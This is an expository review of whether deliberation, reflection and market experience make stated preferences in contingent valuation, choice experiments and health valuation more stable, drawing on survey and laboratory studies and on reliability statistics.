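# Do deliberation and reflection make stated preferences more stable?

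## Stated preferences and the case for deliberating first

A stated preference (sometimes called an elicited preference) is one that a person reports when asked, rather than one that an observer infers from what the person buys or does. Governments and health services collect stated preferences because much of what they pay for, such as protecting a species of bird, has no market to show what people want. A long-standing worry is that a person asked the same question a month later may give a different answer. Environmental economists and political scientists have proposed much the same remedy, which is to let people learn about the issue, think about it and discuss it before they answer.

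Around 2000, interviewers visited households across Scotland to ask about wild geese. Hanley, Wright and colleagues describe the survey in *Willingness to pay for the conservation and management of wild geese*, a report for Scottish ministers, and MacMillan, Philip and colleagues (2002) reproduce the payment question in *Valuing the non-market benefits of wild goose conservation*. Geese that winter in Scotland graze on pasture and young cereal crops. The government was compensating farmers for the damage, and the researchers wanted to know whether the public got value for that money. The interviewer explained the situation and described a project, which in one version would raise the numbers of all four main species by 10%. The interviewer asked whether the respondent supported the project, then asked them to suppose that it would raise their household's tax every year for the next ten years.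 The interviewer read out eight yearly sums, which ranged from 75 pence to £220 on one version of the card. For each sum, the respondent picked one of five answers, from definitely paying to definitely not paying.

A person interviewed at their door has to absorb facts about a subject that may be entirely new to them, recall anything else relevant, settle on a sum the household can afford, and tell it to a stranger. MacMillan and colleagues estimated that such interviews last ten to thirty minutes, with perhaps as little as five spent on the valuation question. One woman in the Scottish survey had just come home from dinner with friends, who waited while she answered. Hanley and colleagues suspected that people "questioned without warning" about a topic they knew little about might not give a considered opinion at all.

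### Ways of asking

The goose interview is a case of contingent valuation, a survey method that describes a good not sold in markets and asks what people would pay for it. Their willingness to pay is the most they say they would give. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, reserve the term contingent valuation for surveys that value a change as an indivisible whole. The interviewer may read out a list of sums, as in Scotland, or name one cost and ask whether the respondent would vote for the change at that cost. Surveys are the only known way to put a value on something for people who never use it, such as a household that will never watch the geese but would be sorry to lose them. The first empirical study using the method dates from 1963. By 1965 a critic named Scott had written, "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical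 response," a line still quoted about the method.

In a choice experiment, respondents choose between versions of a good that differ in their attributes, including price, and don't have to state how much they would pay. One card in the Scottish study offered Policy A, which would protect endangered geese on special reserves only, keep their numbers the same and cost £10 a year, and Policy B, which would protect them at all sites in Scotland, raise their numbers by 25% and cost £60 a year. Respondents could also choose neither. The analyst uses many such choices to estimate how much weight people give each attribute, then divides an attribute's weight by the weight on price. Suppose that an end to shooting adds 0.2 to the appeal of a policy and each extra pound of tax takes away 0.02. People then behave as if an end to shooting were worth 0.2 / 0.02 = £10 a year to them.

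Health economists mostly want a number for how good or bad a state of health is, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. In time trade-off interviews, they get this number by asking people to trade length of life for better health. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005) give an example in *Trading people versus trading time*. The interviewer describes two people aged 30, one who will live 50 more years with paraplegia and one who will live a shorter time in perfect health. The interviewer then varies the shorter time until the respondent can no longer say who is better off. If that happens at 40 years, the value of life with paraplegia is 40 / 50 = 0.8. Many versions ask respondents to imagine themselves in the condition instead. Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and six co-authors (2026) used time trade-off interviews about 102 health states to build *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*,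 a table of values for a standard health questionnaire. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England*, NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, has required that table in its standard analyses for adults since 27 August 2026.

Person trade-off asks respondents to decide for others, for example by saying how many patients a health service would have to cure of moderate leg pain for that to be as good as curing 100 patients of severe shortness of breath. In *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, Fang, Su and Wu (2025) told respondents to imagine dividing up a health budget, adjusted the number of patients by halves over successive choices until only a narrow range remained, then asked for the exact figure within it. Someone whose time trade-off answer values life with paraplegia at 0.8, and who cares only about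 the total amount of health, should find saving 125 people with paraplegia as good as saving 100 without, since 125 × 0.8 = 100. Someone who gives the same time trade-off answer but thinks every life has the same claim to rescue will find saving 100 people with paraplegia as good as saving 100 without. The two methods can therefore give different results for a person whose views have not changed.

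### Ways of deliberating

Reflection is thinking a question over alone, with or without new information. Deliberation is discussing it with others, usually with information and a facilitator, before answering. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) observe in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* that the root of both is weighing, which a person can do alone or with others. They set five conditions for a discussion to count as deliberation. Participants should back their arguments with reasonably accurate facts, answer arguments with counter-arguments, listen civilly, judge arguments on their merits rather than by who made them, and consider every view that a sizeable part of the population holds.

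MacMillan and colleagues proposed the market stall as a form of contingent valuation for unfamiliar goods. Five to ten people attend two one-hour meetings about a week apart. The researcher plays the vendor and answers questions, with the participants as customers. At the first meeting they receive a folder about the project, hear how payment would work, discuss whatever they like, and then write down what they would pay and seal it in an envelope. During the week they keep a diary of their thoughts and of anything relevant they read or watch. They can also talk to their families, which matters because households usually make decisions about a household tax together. At the second meeting they raise anything still unclear and answer the payment question again, still in private.

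The market stall grew out of the citizens' jury. In their review *What can deliberative approaches bring to the monetary valuation of ecosystem services?*, Bunse, Rendon and Luque (2015) trace juries to the United States and Germany in the early 1970s. Organisers recruit 12 to 16 people who broadly resemble their community. Over a few days, the jurors hear and question witnesses, debate, and settle on a recommendation, which need not be unanimous and is not binding. Organisers usually ask jurors for a course of action and seldom for a price, partly because jurors may think that adding up private valuations is the wrong way to judge a public project. Some economists have still proposed "value juries", which would name an amount on behalf of society. The term "deliberative monetary valuation" covers any procedure that asks for money values after, or as the result of, group discussion.

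A deliberative poll is larger and comes from political science. The organisers interview a random sample of the public on a policy question, then invite the same people to a weekend of discussion. Those who accept receive briefing papers with the main arguments on each side, typically vetted by an advisory board. At the event, they alternate between randomly assigned small groups with trained moderators and sessions where they put their groups' questions to panels of experts and policy-makers. At the end they answer questions about their views again. In many deliberative polls, the organisers also question a separate random sample that never deliberates, so that they don't mistake the effect of a change in the news for an effect of the weekend. Participants don't have to agree, and the result is a second set of individual opinions. A jury's single recommendation can reveal little about whether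 any one juror's view is stable, unless the organisers also question the jurors individually.

### Information, time and discussion

Fishkin and Luskin say that "learning, thinking, and talking" set a deliberative poll apart from an ordinary one. The market stall and the jury also combine information, time to consider it, and discussion with other people. It is useful to distinguish these three elements because their costs and risks differ. A leaflet is cheap, a week's delay requires a second visit, and bringing people together costs a good deal more. Discussion is also the only element that exposes participants to each other. MacMillan and colleagues warn that a group may develop a norm that members do not like to break, one forceful person may sway the rest, or people may move to more extreme positions than they would have taken alone.

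If a market stall and a doorstep survey produce different answers, the difference alone cannot show which feature of the market stall caused it. MacMillan and colleagues suggest giving some people the same information and time but no group discussion. Even that comparison would not fully isolate the effect of discussion, since people who have a week to think will look things up and talk to their spouses. Deliberative polls have the same problem. Fishkin and Luskin describe how participants who know that a televised event is coming start reading and talking about the subject weeks beforehand, mostly with people who already agree with them. The formats also differ from a survey in ways unrelated to deliberation. The Scottish interviewees told their answers to an interviewer, while the market stall participants wrote theirs down in secret, and a person might well name a smaller sum when nobody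 is listening.

### The argument in four premises

Advocates of deliberation seldom explain in full why they think it makes preferences more stable. The following argument is pieced together from what they write about surveys and polls.

1. People often lack a formed preference about unfamiliar things.
2. Answers given without a formed preference are noisy: they depend on passing circumstances and would come out differently another time.
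3. Information, time and discussion help people to form a preference.
4. A preference formed in this way is steadier than an answer given on the spot.

If all four premises hold, an organisation that wants answers it can rely on should have people deliberate first. Each premise can fail separately, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

It is easy to believe that people often lack a preference to begin with, but hard to check directly. Converse coined the term "nonattitudes" for the resulting answers in 1964, and Fishkin and Luskin think that much of what ordinary polls collect is close to that. It would count against the premise if first answers seemed to reflect existing preferences, for example if people who already cared about wildlife offered more for the geese, or if the sums matched what the same people later gave when asked for real money. Comparing quick answers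 with considered ones would provide a second kind of evidence. Some scholars, whom Fishkin and Luskin label extenuationists, hold that people who know little can use simple cues to arrive near the opinion they would have if they knew more. If so, one group's quick answers should look much like a similar group's considered answers, and the weekend of deliberation was unnecessary.

Asking people the same question twice tests whether their answers are noisy. If they give the same answers the second time, without help or new information, that is evidence against the premise about noise, whichever test is used to measure the agreement. The gap has to be long enough for them to forget what they said and short enough that their circumstances have not changed. A repeatable answer is still weak evidence of a real preference, though. Someone with no idea what geese are worth may take a hint from the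 list of sums, choose one near the middle, and do the same when shown the list again. So the first premise, that people make up their answers on the spot, can be true even if the second, that those answers are noisy, is false.

The third premise faces objections from opposite directions. Those whom Fishkin and Luskin call defeatists think the public is too confused and ignorant to deliberate. Participants who left knowing no more than when they arrived would support this view, which is one reason the organisers of deliberative polls also ask factual questions. Alarmists accept that discussion changes minds but think it does so for the worse, because it favours some groups and pushes opinion further towards what the majority already thought. Changes of view that depended on who was in the room and bore no relation to what people had learned would support the alarmists. Economists who believe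 that people already have stable underlying preferences, which practice and incentives bring out, would also reword the premise to say that people find a preference rather than form one.

The fourth premise does not follow from the first three, so it needs evidence of its own. A person who has heard more considerations may have more reasons to waver, and stability is not among Fishkin and Luskin's five conditions. The first three premises lead one to expect that people will revise their answers while deliberating, so those revisions count neither for nor against the fourth, which concerns what happens afterwards. To test it, researchers have to return later to the people who deliberated, repeat the question, and compare their later changes with those of people who answered the bare question twice over the same interval. The premise fails if both groups' answers change equally. A market stall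 that stops at the second meeting cannot test it, because both answers are given while participants are still supposed to be making up their minds.

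## What it means for a preference to be stable

When people answer the same survey twice, their preferences can be stable by one standard and unstable by another. The average answer may stay the same even though most people change theirs. Studies of deliberation often use "stable" loosely, so it helps to separate these meanings before weighing the evidence.

### Kinds of stability

A preference has individual stability if the person gives the same answer, or nearly the same, when asked again. A group has aggregate stability if its average answer, or the share of people choosing each option, stays the same. The average can stay the same even when individuals change their answers, as long as the increases offset the decreases.

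*Is Public Opinion Stable?* (Druckman and Leeper, 2011) describes an experiment in which individual opinions shifted but the average barely changed. In December 2009, about 1,300 people rated their support for the Patriot Act, a US law that widened surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they rated it again about ten days later. Before each rating, some read that the law helps to catch terrorists, some that it weakens civil liberties, and others both arguments or neither. The experimenters had led 575 participants to form only weak opinions, and these people tended to move towards whichever argument they had read last. Their average on the seven-point scale was 4.40 the first time and 4.38 the second.

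When a government multiplies an average payment by the number of households, only the average needs to be stable, so individuals can change their minds as long as the changes cancel out. But a doctor who asks a patient to choose between surgery and drugs needs that patient's own preference to be stable.

Internal consistency means that the answers one person gives on a single occasion fit together. Someone who prefers goose policy A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent, and so is someone who would pay £50 for a policy but not £20. Jorgensen (2023), in *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method*, proposes assessing reliability this way, by asking each respondent about at least four prices in random order and checking how closely the answers go together. This takes one survey instead of two, and it does not assume that preferences for unfamiliar public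 goods stay the same between surveys. But a respondent's mood and misunderstandings that day can affect all the answers. Someone who takes the first price as a hint about what the geese are worth, and answers the other questions to match, will look highly consistent but may name a quite different sum a month later.

Self-reported certainty is how sure people say they are. On the Scottish goose card, it was recorded with five possible answers. According to *External Validity of Contingent Valuation*, adjusting for self-reported certainty narrows the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. But measuring certainty can't replace a retest, since a person can feel sure today and equally sure of something else in a month.

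The quality of a preference is the degree to which it is based on accurate beliefs and on what the person cares about. Quality is the hardest of these properties to measure, and it is tempting to treat stability as a sign of it.

### Two cases

A respondent who knows nothing about geese might pick a sum near the middle of the card each time he is asked. His individual stability is perfect and his answers are consistent, but he would have picked a larger sum if the card had listed larger ones. A researcher would find this out only by changing the card.

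People can also cling to a poorly founded answer because they resist whatever contradicts it. In the Patriot Act experiment, the experimenters led another set of participants to form strong opinions. These people kept the view they had formed after the first argument, even when they read the opposing one ten days later. They also rated the opposing argument as less effective than people who had read it first did. The civil liberties argument scored 4.84 out of 7 among those who read it first and 4.40 among those who had already read about terrorism. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) found the same attachment to whichever argument came first, and suggest that stable opinions may often reflect a biased search for information. One possible reason people's answers hold steadier after a discussion is therefore that it has made them more resistant to opposing arguments.

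Suppose a woman says she would pay £40 for a vaccine that she assumes always works, then lowers her answer to £20 when she learns that it is only half effective. She values protection against the disease as much as before, but the vaccine provides less of it than she thought. Her second answer is better, although a comparison of the two would rate her as less stable than if she had ignored the new information and repeated £40. If she still says £20 a month later, her preference has been stable since she learned the facts, which is the period that matters for judging whether deliberation works.

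### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of answers that stay the same. It suits choices between a few options but works poorly for sums of money, because it treats a move from £20 to £21 like a move from £20 to £200. It also depends on the number of options, since people answering at random would repeat their answer half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

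A test–retest correlation shows whether the people who gave high answers the first time also gave high answers the second time. Jorgensen stresses that this kind of reliability requires people to keep their rank order, but not to repeat their answers. If three people offer £10, £20 and £30, and later offer £15, £25 and £35, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every offer rose by £5.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* distinguishes two common versions. The consistency version ignores a shift that affects everyone alike, so it also gives 1 for these three people. The agreement version counts the shift as disagreement and gives 0.89. If everyone in a group learned that the vaccine was half effective and cut their answer in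 half, the correlation would still be 1, the share of identical answers would be zero, and the agreement version would fall.

Choice experiments do not usually yield a separate estimate of what each person would pay, so analysts look at the error variance in the model. They assume that each option's appeal depends on its attributes, plus a random part that varies from one choice to the next. The larger the variance of the random part, the closer the choices come to coin tosses. Analysts cannot observe the random part directly, but noisier choices shrink all the estimated weights by the same proportion. If people in the goose example began to choose more regularly and the weights on an end to shooting and on price doubled, to 0.4 and 0.04, an end to shooting would still be worth £10, and the standard deviation of the error would have halved. People can therefore choose more consistently without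 changing what they would pay.

### What moves a reliability figure

Both kinds of correlation rest on the same idea. Each answer is the sum of a true value, which is what the person really thinks, and an error, which changes from one occasion to the next. Then:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The true variance is how much people really differ from one another, and the error variance is how much one person's answers scatter around that person's own true value. If true values don't change and the errors on two occasions are unrelated, the two sets of answers vary together only because of the true values. The correlation between them then equals the true variance divided by the sum of the true and error variances.

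The table shows three cases, in pounds. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two answers, which is the square root of twice the error variance.

| | True variance | Error variance | Reliability | Typical change in one person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any discussion | 4 | 4 | 4 / 8 = 0.50 | £2.83 |
| Discussion halves the error | 4 | 2 | 4 / 6 = 0.67 | £2.00 |
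| Discussion halves the error and the differences between people | 2 | 2 | 2 / 4 = 0.50 | £2.00 |

In the bottom row, each person becomes steadier by the same amount as in the middle row, but reliability returns to its starting value. Discussion may well have this effect, since people who hear the same facts and arguments often end up closer together. Conversely, if discussion drove people apart and left the error unchanged, reliability would rise although nobody had become steadier. Researchers testing whether deliberation makes individuals steadier should therefore report the error variance as well as the correlation.

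In health economics, Smith (2007) found in *The relationship between reliability and size of willingness-to-pay values* that larger sums were more reliable. He suggested that people think harder before naming a large sum, and that the extra thought makes it more stable. Shiell and McIntosh (2008) replied in *Subject variation more than values clarification explains the reliability* that people also differ more from each other when the sums are large. They attributed 75% of the rise in reliability to those wider differences, and found no simple relationship between the size of the sum and the error. Smith's explanation may still be partly right, but their result removes most of his evidence for it.

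The formula also makes no allowance for real changes of mind, so a retest can't distinguish the woman in the vaccine example from people who misread the question. And it assumes that everyone's error is equally large, which *Putting the individual into reliability* questions. If a discussion made answers more stable for half the group and less stable for the other half, the average error might not change.

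Random error also makes preferences between two options look less stable than they are. Someone who always prefers Policy A might pick it only 90% of the time because she sometimes misreads the card or ticks the wrong box. On a retest, she will switch from A to B with probability 0.9 × 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.1 × 0.9, so her answers will differ 18% of the time even though her preference never changes.

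*TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) presents a way to separate such slips from real changes in preference. The researcher gives people each choice at least twice in the same sitting, with other questions in between, and assumes that preferences don't change within the sitting, so any switching there must be error. If 18% switch within a sitting and 24% switch over a month, then about 10% of people really changed their preference, because 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82 ≈ 0.24. This calculation assumes that slips are equally likely whichever option a person prefers, but the paper's model can drop that assumption.

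### How much answers change without deliberation

Whether deliberation makes answers steadier depends on how steady they were to begin with. In the sound retests of willingness to pay that Jorgensen reviewed, most correlations lie between 0.50 and 0.70, with a full range of 0.30 to 0.95. A correlation of 0.60 means that 40% of the variation in answers is error or real change. Jorgensen notes that researchers in other areas of social science conventionally look for at least 0.70. Money questions may be less reliable than some alternatives. In *Willingness to pay*, a study of people with mild to severe illness, the retest correlation was 0.66 for money values and 0.82 for the standard gamble, which asks what risk of death a person would accept for a chance of full health.

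Shiell and Hawe (2006), in *Test-retest reliability of willingness to pay*, interviewed a random sample of the population face to face three times over five weeks, asking each time what people would pay for a hypothetical intervention. They judged the reliability acceptable but not substantial. The average shifted between the first and second interviews, so the small changes in people's answers did not all cancel out, and some people changed their answers more than others. The results were sensitive to the high sums that four participants named. This is a common problem with willingness to pay, because a few large answers can dominate both the average and the correlation between interviews.

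Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, repeated a choice experiment about wind farms in central Germany after eleven months. The same 172 people made the same five choices both times, by telephone and with the materials in front of them. In each choice, they could keep the cheapest programme for building turbines or pay a monthly surcharge for one of two others, which might keep turbines further from homes or do less harm to the red kite, a bird of prey.

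Only 59% of the 860 choices were the same both times. Chance alone would have produced about 34% agreement, given how often people picked each programme, so kappa was 0.38. A fifth of the respondents repeated all five choices and 6% repeated none. Yet the overall shares hardly changed, because switches in opposite directions roughly cancelled out. The share choosing the free programme went from 37% to 35%, and the other two shares changed by about a point each. Of the switches between the two programmes that cost money, 73 went one way and 68 the other.

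These people were more consistent about whether to pay at all than the share of identical choices suggests, since 75% of their choices held on that question. The amounts they would pay for particular improvements were also fairly steady. Only one of eight estimates changed significantly, with the value of moving turbines from 750 to 1,500 metres away falling from €1.90 to €0.93 a month. But the estimates were so imprecise that the test could not detect a drop of about a quarter in the value of halving the harm to red kites, from €2.76 to €2.03. A test of all the weights together did show that they had changed.

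Liebe and colleagues also estimated that the error variance was 14% lower in the second survey, which they interpreted as a slight learning effect. They report the difference as statistically significant, but their figures give little support for that. Allowing the error variance to differ between the two surveys improved the model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by only 0.18, while the usual test requires about 1.9. Studies with more rounds are needed to tell whether people get steadier with repetition.

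Liebe and colleagues set their result beside three retests of choice experiments in health and social care, all of which found more agreement.

| What people chose between | Options per choice | Time between surveys | Identical choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments for knee injuries (students) | 2 | 2 weeks | 86% |
| Social care (people aged 60 and over) | 2 | 11 to 60 days | 82% |
| Arthritis medicines (patients) | 2 | 4 months | 76% |
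| Wind power programmes (residents) | 3 | 11 months | 59% |

Agreement falls as the gap lengthens, but time may not be the only cause. The wind study offered three options, and its respondents judged landscapes and birds, while the arthritis patients judged medicines for a disease they had. People in the shorter studies may also have remembered their earlier answers. Among the older people, a 10% rate of slips with no changes of mind would produce exactly the 82% agreement observed, in which case deliberation could improve little except the slips. The wind study leaves much more room for improvement. On this evidence, individuals' unaided answers are noisy to a degree that varies a great deal with the question, and groups' answers are much less noisy.

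### A design that can show greater stability

Asking people once before a discussion and once after it cannot show that their preferences became more stable, because a single answer after deliberation doesn't show how much a person's answers would vary if they were asked again. The change between the two answers combines the error in each with whatever the person learned. A small change may mean only that people weren't listening to the discussion.

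We also can't tell from the spread of answers in a single round after a discussion whether the answers have become more reliable. Suppose the variance across the group was 8 before the discussion, half from true differences and half from error, and fell to 4 afterward. The discussion might have removed all the error and left the true differences intact, which would raise reliability (the share of variance that comes from true differences) from 0.50 to 1. Or it might have halved both, which would leave reliability at 0.50.

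A better design starts with one pool of people and randomly assigns some of them to deliberate. Without random assignment, the people who agree to spend a weekend on goose policy may be those who already had settled views on it. After the deliberation, the researcher asks both groups the same question, then asks it again several weeks later without providing any new information. The researcher then compares how far each person's answer moved between the two times. If the changes have a variance of 8 among those who never deliberated and 4 among those who did, deliberation has halved the error variance from 4 to 2, regardless of its effect on the average answer. A news story during those weeks would reach both groups, so it would not by itself create a difference between them.

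All participants should answer the same number of times, because practice with a question might make their answers more stable even without deliberation. Asking some questions twice in each sitting, as Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca recommend, would show how much of the change between sittings came from mistakes in answering.

Losing people between surveys is a serious threat to this design. Liebe and colleagues contacted 298 of their original respondents and got 172 second interviews. Most of the others refused. Those who took part again were older and better off on average than those who did not. In a deliberation experiment where one group has to attend meetings and the other only answers a questionnaire, different kinds of people may drop out of each group, and the two would then no longer be comparable.

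Shiell, Hawe and Fletcher (2003), in *Reliability of health utility measures and a test of values clarification*, came close to this design. They randomly assigned people to a standard interview about the value of health states or to one with a brief added exercise to encourage reflection, and questioned both groups three times over five weeks. Both methods they used to value health were acceptably reliable. The exercise changed some people's answers, but the changes cancelled out, and the average values did not differ significantly between the groups or over time. Shiell and colleagues concluded that existing methods are good enough for analyses of groups, but warned against drawing conclusions about individuals from one study. The averages don't show whether the people who reflected changed their answers less from one interview to the next, and a brief exercise is a much weaker treatment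 than a week with a diary or a weekend of discussion.

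## Whether preferences are discovered or constructed

People whose answers become more stable with practice or thought may be discovering what they already wanted, or they may have made up an answer at the start and become attached to it. Economists usually assume that people have stable preferences before anyone asks about them, but many psychologists do not. The disagreement matters because deliberation can help people discover a preference only if they already have one.

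The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh write in *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* that, in Plott's view, people may at first make unfamiliar decisions on impulse, but their decisions become less random and more rational as they learn about the situation and their own attitudes. This takes practice, feedback on the consequences of each decision, and a belief that those consequences are real. On Plott's account, a householder in the goose survey already placed some value on geese, and the sum she named at the door was a poor guess at it.

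Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in 1993 that people often construct a preference for something unfamiliar when a decision requires one. Such a preference may depend on the order of the options or on an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand, and the person may soon forget it. Plott objected that this view undermines the foundations of rational choice theory. Constructed preferences do not make surveys pointless, though, since people also buy and vote on unfamiliar things in real life. Gregory and his co-authors thought researchers should make sure that respondents have the relevant information and reason well. Many advocates of deliberation would agree, but if preferences are constructed, a good discussion produces a well-made preference rather than uncovering an existing one.

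Matthews and colleagues worked out what each view implies for repeated questions. If people discover a preference they already have, their random error should shrink with repetition, so their second and third answers should agree more closely than their first and second. If they construct a new preference each time, there is no reason to expect agreement to improve, particularly once they have forgotten their earlier answers.

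Neither an improvement in agreement between repeated answers nor a lack of one would settle whether preferences are discovered or constructed. People can also repeat an answer they invented, such as a sum near the middle of the card. If agreement fails to improve, a defender of Plott can reply that the respondents had no feedback. A sharper test would give people different starting points, for example by mentioning £5 to some and £50 to others, and then give everyone the same practice. The two groups' averages should move closer together if people are discovering what geese are worth to them, but each group may stay near the sum it heard if they are constructing an answer.

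### Learning the task and learning one's tastes

Plott's account covers two sorts of learning, which *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) separates using terms from Braga and Starmer (2005). Institutional learning concerns the objective circumstances of a decision. In the goose survey, it would include realising that the tax runs for ten years and leaves less money for everything else. Value learning concerns one's own tastes, such as how much one minds whether the geese are there. The two often happen together. *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice* (Liu and Trueblood) gives the example of a mattress shopper, who has to lie on several to learn both how firm each one is and how firm a mattress they like.

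Experimenters can isolate institutional learning by telling participants what an item is worth to them. If the experimenter promises to buy a token back for £3, participants have no taste to discover and only have to work out how to bid sensibly. Delaney and colleagues report that people who repeated a task of this kind in a 2004 experiment by Noussair and co-authors could converge on the assigned value. Practice can therefore make answers more accurate without teaching people about their tastes.

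Humphrey, Lindsay and Starmer (2012) compared how practice in choosing and experience of the goods influence the endowment effect, people's reluctance to trade away something they have just received. Letting people consume some of the goods beforehand had no effect, but practice in choosing made them trade more. That fits institutional learning better than value learning, since people unsure of their tastes should have gained more from trying the goods.

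A workshop can make people's answers more stable simply because they now understand the question. That is useful, but it is not evidence that the participants discovered an underlying value they already had for the good.

### Coherent arbitrariness

In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec coined the term "coherent arbitrariness" for valuations that are consistent with one another but depend on an arbitrary starting point. Suppose an interviewer asks one group whether they would pay £5 a year for a goose reserve and another group whether they would pay £50, then asks everyone the most they would pay for one, two or three reserves. The £5 group offers £8, £14 and £18 on average, and the £50 group offers £32, £56 and £72.

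Both groups offer more for more reserves, and both value two reserves 75% more than one, so either group would pass a check for consistency. But the people who heard the larger sum offer exactly four times as much, and the answers don't show which level is right, or whether there is a right level. A government might still find the answers useful for ranking several projects, because the ratios agree, but it could not rely on them to compare the benefit of one reserve with its cost.

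*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that Ariely and colleagues found that an arbitrary number still affected people's valuations in repeated markets, where experience of buying and selling might have been expected to remove the effect.

In a Dutch survey, people's answers were fairly steady and also depended on the first sum they were shown. Brouwer (2012), in *Constructed preference stability*, mailed questionnaires about protected areas in the North Sea to 7,000 households, of which 17% replied. He asked people whether they would pay a particular sum, between €5 and €250, in extra tax each year, and later asked for the most they would pay. People shown a larger first sum named a larger maximum. The first sum was by far the clearest influence in his statistical model, ahead of household income.

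Brouwer tested an idea from Bateman and colleagues, who in 2008 asked people a series of valuation questions about different goods, each with a follow-up question at another price. They argued that people learn as they go, so the last answer is the most reliable. This conflicts with the advice, endorsed by the US agency NOAA, to ask a single yes-or-no question. Brouwer therefore gave one group a single price and another group a follow-up price as well, then telephoned both groups two weeks later to ask the same questions again.

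The average for the single-price group fell 13%, from €187 to €163. For the group that also got a follow-up question, the average based on the opening price alone fell 3%, from €142 to €137, and the average based on both prices fell less than 2%. Brouwer concludes that the follow-up question made preferences more stable, but none of these changes is statistically significant. The single-price group had only 89 members, and its average in the first survey was already €44 higher than the other group's, which is more than the €24 fall that the follow-up question supposedly prevented. Brouwer also compared group averages, not individual answers. Memory may have made answers more stable too, since 45% of respondents correctly recalled the exact maximum they had named.

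### Repeated markets

Laboratory markets come closer than surveys to meeting Plott's conditions, because people trade for real money, see the price and trade again. Researchers have used them to test whether two well-known inconsistencies fade with experience. The first is that people typically demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, a gap too large for standard theory to explain. The second is preference reversal, in which people's choice between two bets conflicts with the prices they put on them. Loomes and colleagues used a safer bet with an 81% chance of winning £4 and a riskier bet with a 19% chance of winning £18. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

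A market might correct such inconsistencies by making mistakes expensive. Suppose five people bid for a bet, the price is the middle bid, and the two people who bid more than that buy at that price. One woman bids £6, though the bet is worth only £3 to her. If the price is £4, she loses £1 and has reason to bid less next time. If the price is £7, she buys nothing and loses nothing, so she has no reason to change her bid, though it is just as mistaken. Loomes and colleagues call this kind of correction market discipline. It should eventually make the price reflect what the bet is worth to the people whose bids set it, but it can leave everyone else's bids wrong. Someone who tells an interviewer that she would pay £50 for geese gets no such correction.

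Market experience can also reduce inconsistencies without anyone discovering a preference. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) proposed that people may adjust their valuations towards the prices they see, an effect they called shaping. In a second-price auction, the price is the second-highest bid, which is well above what most bidders offered, so shaping would raise their later bids. When people are selling, the market price is the second-lowest asking price, so shaping would lower their later asking prices. The gap between buying and selling valuations would close, but only because of how the auction sets its price.

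In 2001, Knetsch, Tang and Thaler reported that when ten people repeatedly bid for coffee mugs in second-price auctions, buyers' bids rose and sellers' demands fell. When the auctions instead set the price at the ninth bid or demand, buyers' bids fell and sellers' demands rose. If the participants had been discovering what a mug was worth to them, the auction rule should not have changed whether their bids and demands rose or fell.

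For their 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues designed an auction that would not push buyers and sellers towards each other. They put 175 students into 33 trading groups of five or seven and set the price at the middle bid or demand. Each auction ran for six rounds. At the end, the experimenters randomly picked either one round or the final choice between the bets and carried it out for real money. They also analysed the market prices separately, because shaping pulls the other bids towards the middle one but does not move the middle one.

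The gap between buying and selling prices shrank. In the sixth round, individuals still asked more for a bet than they would pay for it, but market prices in the two kinds of auction no longer differed significantly. Both findings fit market discipline, which should correct market prices before it corrects individuals. However, with only 33 groups, a small remaining gap in market prices would have been hard to detect, and the average difference was still positive. The gap varied from person to person almost as much as it had in the first round, which suggests a source of random variation that trading did not remove.

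Trading did much less to reduce preference reversals. The table shows how many of the 175 participants were inconsistent.

| How people priced the bets | Type of inconsistency | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 49 | 42 |
| Selling | Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 10 | 19 |
| Buying | Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 39 | 41 |
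| Buying | Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 10 | 12 |

The total went from 59 to 61 among sellers and from 49 to 53 among buyers. After six rounds, about a third of participants still gave prices that contradicted their choice. This is limited evidence about discovery because the experimenters did not play out the bets between rounds. Participants got feedback on prices and on whether they had traded, but they did not experience owning a bet that usually pays nothing.

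Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, ran two experiments on preference reversals in repeated auctions. They found little sign that people moved their bids towards earlier prices, but strong evidence that they lowered their bids after a bad outcome. The usual reversal disappeared with some market experience, but the opposite reversal emerged with more. Had the experiments ended between these two points, they would have suggested that experience makes people consistent. The reaction to bad outcomes may explain the opposite reversal. A bet with a small chance of a large prize loses most of the time, so people who cut their price after each loss can end up pricing it too low to be consistent with their choices. Participants learned from feedback, but they did not converge on a settled preference.

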